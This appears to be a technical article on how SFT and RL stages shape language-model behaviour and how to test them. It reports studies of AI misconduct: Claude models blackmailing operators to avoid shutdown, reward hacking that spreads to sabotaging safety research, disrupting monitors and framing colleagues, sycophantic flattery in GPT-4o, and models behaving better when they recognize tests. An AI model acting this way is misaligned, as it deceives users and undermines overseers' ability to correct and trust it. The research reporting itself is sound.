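| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

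Running SFT first gave a better final score in seven of the eight comparisons and made almost no difference in the eighth. It helped the strongest model least. Yu and colleagues explain that weak models produce too few correct answers.

In the GRPO runs without SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on MathVerse and We-Math rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The We-Math score fell whether the runs used 5,000 or 10,000 problems. Running SFT first reduced the problem, although the reward then rose more slowly. Across the models, GRPO alone finished with a higher reward than SFT followed by GRPO, but its accuracy was lower or about the same, so final reward was a poor basis for choosing between the two pipelines.

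Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, a term that also covers cheating, such as a coding model that learns to exploit its tests. They don't show any examples of the model cheating, and overfitting seems at least as likely. Format counts for only a tenth of the reward, so once nearly every answer has the right format, the reward can rise further only if the model gets more training problems right.

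The model could raise its reward by remembering answers. The runs that compared different amounts of data lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts problems rather than sampled answers, the model went through the 5,000-problem set about 20 times. The main run made two passes through 30,000 problems, and its final scores on MathVerse and We-Math were well above the starting model's. The model could also gain reward by guessing, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns as much as a sound solution.

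Testing saved RL checkpoints on MathVerse would have revealed the decline. To find the cause, the researchers could also have computed the same reward on held-out problems from the training datasets. If the held-out reward stalled while the training reward rose, the model was overfitting to its training problems. If both rewards rose while MathVerse accuracy fell, the training datasets were probably a poor match for the benchmark.

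The same study found that SFT on 2,000 examples performed about as well as GRPO on 20,000. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an SFT example includes a full solution, often from a larger model, while GRPO gets only the final answer to check against. SFT also made ten passes through its 2,000 examples. With 10,000 to 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse. The result is most useful to a team that has few training problems and a good model to write solutions.

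### Why SFT helped in one study and hurt in another

Eight months earlier, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with models from the same families. SFT on 25,000 examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on six benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.6, and SFT on 126,000 lowered it to 12.7. RL didn't make up the loss. After GRPO, the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 32.5 without prior SFT and 19.8 with it.

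The reward was misleading in this study too, but at the start of RL. A 3B model given SFT on 10,000 examples began with a reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without SFT. By the end, the SFT model had reached only about 0.35, while the model without SFT had reached 0.5 and did better on the benchmarks. The final reward ranked the two models correctly here, but not in the later study.

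Both results can hold because the SFT examples were so different. Yu and colleagues used solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 32B sibling, which had seen the images and write much as the students do. Chen, Tu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images:

1. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption for each image.
2. DeepSeek-R1 answered the question from the caption, under instructions to write as if it were looking at the image.
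3. Another model removed any mention of a caption.
4. A checker kept the examples whose final answers were correct.

A student trained on these examples learns to write confident descriptions of an image in the style of a model that never saw it. For the smaller SFT sets, the researchers also chose the examples to which small Qwen models assigned the lowest probability, because they expected harder examples to teach more. Their finding that even 5,000 examples hurt therefore comes from text that is especially unlike what the student would write. In the PEAR experiments, SFT on text that the student was unlikely to write also led to worse results after RL.

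Yu and colleagues tested part of this explanation. SFT on another dataset, Eureka-Distill, damaged general visual skills more than SFT on the Qwen solutions did. But they didn't use captions or measure maths in that comparison, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

The length limit in testing may also account for some of the damage. Chen, Tu and colleagues cut off every test answer at 800 tokens. The training examples they print are a few hundred words long, so many answers would have fitted, but a long attempt at a hard problem would have scored zero even if it was going well.

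In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) allowed 24,000 tokens and got a less extreme result. SFT on Eureka-Distill raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on five benchmarks from 50.3 to 51.4. RL alone raised it to 55.1, but RL after SFT left it at 51.4. A short token limit therefore can't fully explain why SFT sometimes hinders RL.

The choice of teacher also mattered. SFT on 1,000 text-only questions with DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised the average to 52.5, while the same questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions lowered it to 48.7. R1's solutions helped when it could read the whole question, which suggests that the captions were a bigger problem than R1 itself.

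In their experiments, SFT on long solutions helped with the hardest questions and hurt on the easiest, where the model tended to overthink. SFT can therefore raise the average score on one benchmark and lower it on another simply because the second contains more easy questions.

The scores in *SFT or RL?* and *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* aren't directly comparable either. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.2 on We-Math in the first and 62.7 in the second. The first used We-Math's strict scoring rule, which probably explains most of the gap. A clean test would train one student on both kinds of solution to the same questions and score it with the same rule and a generous length limit.

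### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case had far wider consequences because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model. OpenAI starts from a pretrained model, runs SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then runs RL with several reward signals at once. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

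The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

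A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one still works perfectly. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. (OpenAI hasn't published its rewards or their weights, so these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
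| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main reward is higher for honest answers in both rows, but in the second row RL makes flattery more likely. The total reward starts to favor flattery when the thumbs reward has a third of the weight. Several small changes could together push the total past that point, even if none would alone.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The company decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results and release the update.

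The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

After the launch, events moved quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
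- By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Friday 2 May, it published the longer account.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

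Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported a stronger internal warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users. Three employees told the journalists that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the reporting suggests that at least some staff had correctly identified the problem.

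Returning to the previous version also didn't fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If so, the changes introduced in April can't be the only cause.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time and retrains the model. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI already used thumbs ratings in training. Outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward, how much came from the other changes and how much existed before the update.

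In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a model to predict thumbs ratings and then over-optimized GPT-4o against it. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. With thumbs ratings, the same person always does both. Lambert's inference is plausible, but it is based on the same public account.

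### Reward over-optimization

Developers often can't measure what they want for every answer, so they train on a proxy, such as users' ratings or accuracy on a fixed set of problems. Over-optimization means raising the proxy score past the point where it still tracks the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training policies on smaller reward models that imitated it. The large model's scores for the policies' answers first rose and then fell.

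Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. If RL fully optimizes a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β, the policy it reaches is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimization. If g is 1 for answers that agree with a user's false belief and 0 for the rest, the rate of agreement changes by

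Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with very high rewards.

The average reward can point the wrong way. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes half the time, and every answer that corrects the user earns 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers are bland and earn 0, but the tenth is charming and earns 1. Here is what the formula gives:

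| Optimization | Average reward | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 50% |
| Light (β = 1/2) | 0.48 | 38% |
| Strong (β = 1/6) | 0.82 | 67% |

Answers that correct the user score much higher on average, so light training makes the model less sycophantic. But strong training favors the highest-scoring answers, which are charming and agree with the user. The reward rises throughout training, and a team that measured sycophancy only after a short trial would have concluded that the reward was safe.

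Errors in a reward matter when they favour a particular kind of answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

In a legal reasoning run, the harm appeared very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports these GRPO results, with accuracy on 84 held-out questions:

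| Step (of 476) | Reward | KL divergence | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 0.002 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 0.007 | 33% |

With 84 questions, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about five points, but the decline was clear in a larger test after training. Of 320 questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. KL divergence was of little use as a warning, since it was still below 0.01 when accuracy had fallen by a third. Testing every 15 steps would have caught the problem in the first tenth of the run.

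A reward can also mislead when it stays flat. Verma trained a search agent on F1, which usually gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the correct one. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of answers that matched exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris France", the answer includes the correct word but only half of its words are right, so it scores 0.67 on F1 and zero on exact match.

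Better feedback data allow more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer in the universe of possible answers is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, and the policy risks fitting errors in the learned reward.

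The experiments on the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. As M rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality closely followed √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that range. The data couldn't always distinguish this curve from a plain logarithm, but they clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. Because the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, they don't show directly how fast RL training would reach the limit.

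In that setup the judge itself supplied the comparisons, sometimes with random noise. ChatGPT users who reward flattery introduce a consistent bias, which more ratings won't average out. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could just give OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people like agreement.

### Checking the reward for a particular habit

A year later, OpenAI did trace an unwanted habit to a specific reward. Its models had started using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Investigators compared the rewards for answers that did and didn't mention these creatures on the same RL tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

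The habit also spread beyond that personality. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with it. The SFT data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many answers with these mentions, because developers often reuse RL outputs as SFT examples. A faulty reward can therefore affect the next model's SFT, before its RL begins.

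OpenAI could have usefully run the same comparison on the thumbs reward before RL. It could have sampled answers from the SFT checkpoint to prompts containing a false belief or a bad plan, then compared the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing. As the charming answers show, OpenAI would have needed to look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RL from making a model more sycophantic.

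The measurement most likely to have exposed the GPT-4o problem is how often the model agrees with such prompts, tested after SFT, during RL and on the final candidate. The test should not use thumbs ratings to judge the answers. It was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Running the same test on a second candidate trained without the thumbs reward would also have shown how much that reward contributed to the problem.

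## Alignment training checked before and after RL

RL helped create a bad habit in GPT-4o. Developers also need to know whether the good behavior they trained into a model before RL survives it. The evidence so far suggests that it does when RL rewards similar behavior. It can fade when the reward is the same whether the model's motives are good or bad, and RL that rewards cheating can lead to wider misconduct. Tests run before RL do not reliably predict which of these will happen.

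### The training data Anthropic compared

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models as agents in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model learned that its operators were about to shut it down. Models from several developers sometimes chose to do harm, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In these unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

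Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this by running SFT on Claude Sonnet 4 with different datasets. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of test, called honeypots, that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, keeping only answers that resisted temptation | 30 million | 15% |
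| Similar honeypots, with answers that also discussed values and ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first honeypot dataset showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test, but training on it barely helped. To get answers with better reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be transparent and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them.

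The advice dataset differs more from the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than the topic.

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on the honeypots but differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on honeypots did not improve the overall result on that assessment, and the model trained on advice did best. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

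Training on examples that resemble a test therefore improves the score, but developers can no longer use that score to detect the wider problem.

Anthropic also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. These documents had nothing to do with the blackmail scenario, but the best set lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because these experiments used a different starting model and only the blackmail test.)

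### RL from four starting points

To see whether these improvements would survive RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

1. SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly harmless tasks such as maths and coding;
2. constitution documents, then the same SFT;
3. constitution documents, then SFT on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour;
4. constitution documents, then SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

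The researchers ran RL on each version, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. During the runs, they repeated the honeypot tests, the automated assessment, and the tests of how well the model knew and followed the constitution. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the better-aligned versions kept their lead on all three throughout RL. These versions showed less misconduct and more actively admirable behaviour. The first version also improved during RL but did not catch up.

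The result is encouraging but covers only a favourable kind of RL. The researchers chose harmlessness tasks because these seemed most likely to reduce misconduct, so the experiment shows that good preparation still helps when RL also discourages misconduct. It doesn't show what happens during a long RL run on coding problems. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in tasks that encourage doing so.

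*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of an even earlier change, to the pretraining data, can last through post-training. After identical post-training, a model whose pretraining included extra text about well-behaved AIs had a misconduct rate of 9%, compared with 34% for a model with ordinary pretraining data. Extra text about badly behaved AIs also lowered the rate, though by less. The reduction may occur because a model that has seen more bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

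### When the reward fits two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models managed a fictional shipping business and chose a crew for each voyage. Before SFT, one group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The SFT examples covered only voyages on which both motives led to the same choice.

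Baines and colleagues tested the models on voyages where the crew favoured by the charter was not the most profitable one. GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time after being given the charter documents. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 SFT examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In chat tests, both versions answered correctly about the rules and stated a preference for following them about equally often.

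A further experiment compared SFT and GRPO on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, again using voyages where both motives led to the same answer. After SFT, the model that had read the charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose profit. When the models reasoned before answering, RL reduced the difference only slightly. The model that had read the charter often used ideas from it in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the profitable crew.

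The reward probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Anthropic's RL rewarded the conduct that the documents described. In the shipping experiment, both motives earned the same reward, so RL did nothing to preserve the charter's effect. RL on maths and code may be closer to the shipping experiment, since a correct answer usually earns the same reward whatever the model's motive. However, the shipping task is artificial, and its post-training was short and much simpler than a large AI company's.

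### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

RL can also reward bad conduct. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told models how to exploit the scoring of coding tasks, either in training documents or in the prompt. They then ran RL on coding tasks where those exploits worked. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in unrelated settings, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misconduct emergent misalignment.

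Further safety training on chat prompts made the models behave well in chat tests, but they still misbehaved in agentic ones, so a team that tested only chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that more varied safety training and inoculation prompting did work in the Anthropic study. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during RL that it may use the exploits. Using an exploit is then no longer disobedient, so training is less likely to teach the model to misbehave in general.

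At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained Olmo 3 models on documents about the exploits, ran a short SFT stage and then ran RL on coding problems. These are the misconduct rates after RL, from two runs per model:

| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
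|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

No run had a rate above 7.5% on the two sets of questions. The same models showed far more misconduct in the scenario about framing a colleague. The published overall scores, 5.7% to 12.8%, are too low because they appear to include two discarded tests as zeros. Averaging the four tests in the table gives rates of 8.6% to 19.3%.

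Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the exploits disabled. The 32B model's overall misconduct was clearly higher when it could cheat. The overall difference was less certain for the 7B model, because its misconduct also rose somewhat without cheating. Both models framed a colleague significantly more often after learning to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues tested Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before RL and found that the documents alone had already increased misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. Without this earlier test, Golechha and colleagues could have blamed RL for the increase that the documents caused.

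They also tried inoculation prompting on the 7B model, with unclear results. Runs with these prompts had the highest misconduct rates in the two scenarios. So the remedy doesn't yet seem dependable outside Anthropic's training setup, although this experiment used settings under which misconduct was less likely.

### Predicting misconduct before RL

Eshuijs and colleagues asked whether ordinary safety tests could warn developers before RL starts. They ran GRPO on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in conversations with simulated users. A second model rewarded each answer according to how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users were pleased by answers that encouraged a harmful choice or matched their politics. They measured how much more harmful each chat model's answers to these users were than its answers to the other half.

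The models' earlier scores on five of seven safety benchmarks had no significant correlation with harm after RL in any of the three environments. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark strongly predicted harm when users asked for advice (−0.87, where a negative correlation means that safer models did less harm). They predicted it less well for political questions (−0.57) and were not useful for therapy conversations (+0.31). DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination, had significant correlations in two environments, but with opposite signs.

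The models' initial answers did not predict their behavior after RL well either. In the therapy environment, Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two groups of users alike at first. After RL, the 4B model exploited the easily pleased users more than even the smaller models did.

Sampling helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to such users once in 1,000 attempts. A test of 100 answers has a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones. Each RL run in this study generated about 1,500 answers to these users, which gives a 78% chance of at least one harmful answer that GRPO could reinforce. Taking many samples per prompt can reveal rare harmful answers, just as pass@k with a large k reveals rare correct ones.

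Earlier safety training offered some protection. In the therapy environment, two 7-billion-parameter base models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their size did little or no harm. Larger chat models did less harm than smaller ones in therapy, but in the other two environments they did more harm, possibly because they were better at picking up what the user wanted to hear. A team therefore can't assume that results from a small model will hold for a larger one or for a different task.

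### RL that improves alignment

RL can also strengthen good conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering. They rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They compared this model with one given the same amount of RL on the usual data alone.

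The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a separate run where all of the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a set of impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

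Another run shows that the reward was responsible. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. This also makes it less likely that the main result was luck, a reasonable concern because the reported error bars reflect sampled answers rather than repeated training. The model also gained seven points on a software engineering benchmark, a surprisingly large side effect of training on conversations about topics such as honesty and risk.

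Part of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions both answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also tried to undo the good behaviour by training the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through RL. This comparison can't show that the new reward caused the difference, since ordinary RL might also have made the model harder to change.

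*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL as ways to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. Both methods used prompts from the STAR-1 safety dataset. SFT trained on the dataset's written answers, while RL used scores from a general reward model. The table also includes SFT on another safety dataset, SafeChain. AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety from 0 to 1, and the last two columns show accuracy in percent.

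| Model | Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| | SFT, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
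| | SFT, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| | RL, STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL gave the best safety scores for both models and mostly preserved their reasoning. But it was only modestly better than SFT on good data, and the choice of SFT data mattered more. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe, which shows that a dataset designed to improve safety can reduce it. AIR-Bench measures only how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that also refused harmless ones would score just as well.

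Each RL run started from the original model rather than from a safety-trained SFT checkpoint. The study therefore shows that RL can teach safe behaviour, but it did not test whether behaviour taught by SFT would survive RL.

### Repeating the tests at every checkpoint

To find out which stage changed a model's behavior, developers need to run the same alignment tests at every checkpoint, from before SFT to the end of RL. Some of the tests should be unlike anything in the training data, and developers should keep them out of later training sets. Otherwise they may get a model like Sonnet 4.5, which did well on the familiar test and worse on others.

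The tests should include agentic tasks as well as chat, because chat tests missed most of the problem in both the shipping and reward-hacking experiments. Models that can answer with or without written reasoning need testing both ways. Jia and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's safety score on prompts about deception at 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it.

The grader also has to work equally well at every checkpoint. After RL, a model sometimes writes garbled text, and Golechha and colleagues found that their original graders could misclassify such text as scheming. They switched to a stricter grader that flags only clear misconduct.

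Models that recognize tests are harder to evaluate. Golechha and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and told it that it was being evaluated. This reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically did, although they tested only two models with small samples.

If a model gets better at recognizing tests during training, its scores can improve without any change in how it behaves in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If the share of test scenarios it recognizes rises from 25% to 75%, the measured misconduct rate falls from 15% to 5%.

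Realistic prompts reduce this problem. Sixteen of the 53 tests in the OpenAI study used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, and the model with the new RL data did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53 tests. Some of that difference may be because the model recognized the artificial tests, but the real prompts may also have left less room for improvement.

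Testing in new scenarios also helps find misbehaviour that existing tests don't cover. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. When Anthropic researchers later searched more widely in simulated workplaces, they found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

At each checkpoint, developers can also record how often the model mentions being tested, and compare misconduct rates only in the cases where it doesn't. This won't catch a model that recognizes a test without saying so, but it would show whether an improvement during RL came with a rise in test recognition.

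## Testing both stages as one pipeline

When a final model disappoints, the team usually has one SFT checkpoint, one RL run and a set of charts for each. These can't show which stage caused the problem, because the final score depends on both. To separate their effects, the team needs to run the same RL from several starting points and evaluate every resulting model on the same tests.

### The comparison runs

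The smallest useful set has six models: the base model, an early SFT checkpoint, a late SFT checkpoint, and each of those three after the same RL training. Bansal and colleagues made similar comparisons from their pretraining checkpoints. Comparing RL alone with SFT alone shows which suits the task better, and comparing RL alone with SFT followed by RL shows whether SFT is worth including.

The RL runs should use the same problems in the same order, with the same settings and stopping rule. Training until scores stop improving, as Bansal and colleagues did, compares what each starting point can eventually reach. A team with a fixed budget should give each run equal compute instead. A checkpoint that writes long answers will then get fewer updates, as it would in the real run.

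The scores below are invented. Each row is a separate pipeline, and each number is pass@1 on held-out problems, accurate to about a point.

| Pipeline | Base | Base + RL | Early SFT | Early SFT + RL | Late SFT | Late SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 52 | 35 | 46 | 33 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 46 |
| 3 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 60 | 53 | 55 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 | 58 | 51 | 60 |

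In pipeline 1, RL adds 11 or 12 points from every starting point, so RL works. SFT lowers the score by 5 to 7 points, and a gap of about that size remains after RL. The team should look for a bug in the SFT software, a bad learning rate or unsuitable examples.

In pipeline 2, SFT works, but RL lowers every model's score by 4 or 5 points. The likely causes are the reward and the RL software. If the training reward rose while these scores fell, the reward is the more likely cause.

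Each stage in pipeline 3 works by itself, but the fault is in how they combine. SFT raises the score, and RL adds 12 points to both the base model and the early SFT checkpoint. But RL adds only 2 points to the late checkpoint, which starts 5 points ahead of the early one but finishes 5 points behind it.

Pipeline 4 has no fault. RL does nothing for the base model because the model almost never solves a problem, and SFT fixes that.

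A simple formula separates the combination from the two stages:

interaction = (gain from RL after SFT) − (gain from RL on the base model)

For pipeline 3, the interaction is 12 − 12 = 0 at the early checkpoint and 2 − 12 = −10 at the late one. A negative interaction isn't necessarily a problem. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the longest SFT run had an interaction of 1.2 − 14.7 = −13.5 and the best final score. The choice of pipeline should be based on the final scores, and the interaction helps explain why one pipeline scores higher than another.

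Teams often skip RL on the base model because they don't plan to release the result. The run is worth the compute, since it exposed the harmful SFT recipes in the Qwen3 experiments by Kang and colleagues.

### One set of tests for every model

A pipeline can look like number 3 on maths and number 1 on instruction following, so the team needs to fill in the table once for each capability it cares about. The costs below assume a 500-problem benchmark.

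| Test | What it adds | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, with 4 answers per problem | Quality of a typical answer | 2,000 answers |
| pass@64, with 256 answers per problem | Share of problems on which RL could find something to reward | 128,000 answers |
| Tasks outside the training data | Skills that either stage has damaged | About as much as pass@1, plus the work of writing new tasks |
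| Conduct, in chat and with tools | Bad habits that the reward doesn't penalize | Long agent runs, a grader, and people to check a sample of its decisions |
| Answer length and share of unfinished answers | Loops, padding and answers that hit the limit | Almost nothing, using the pass@1 answers |
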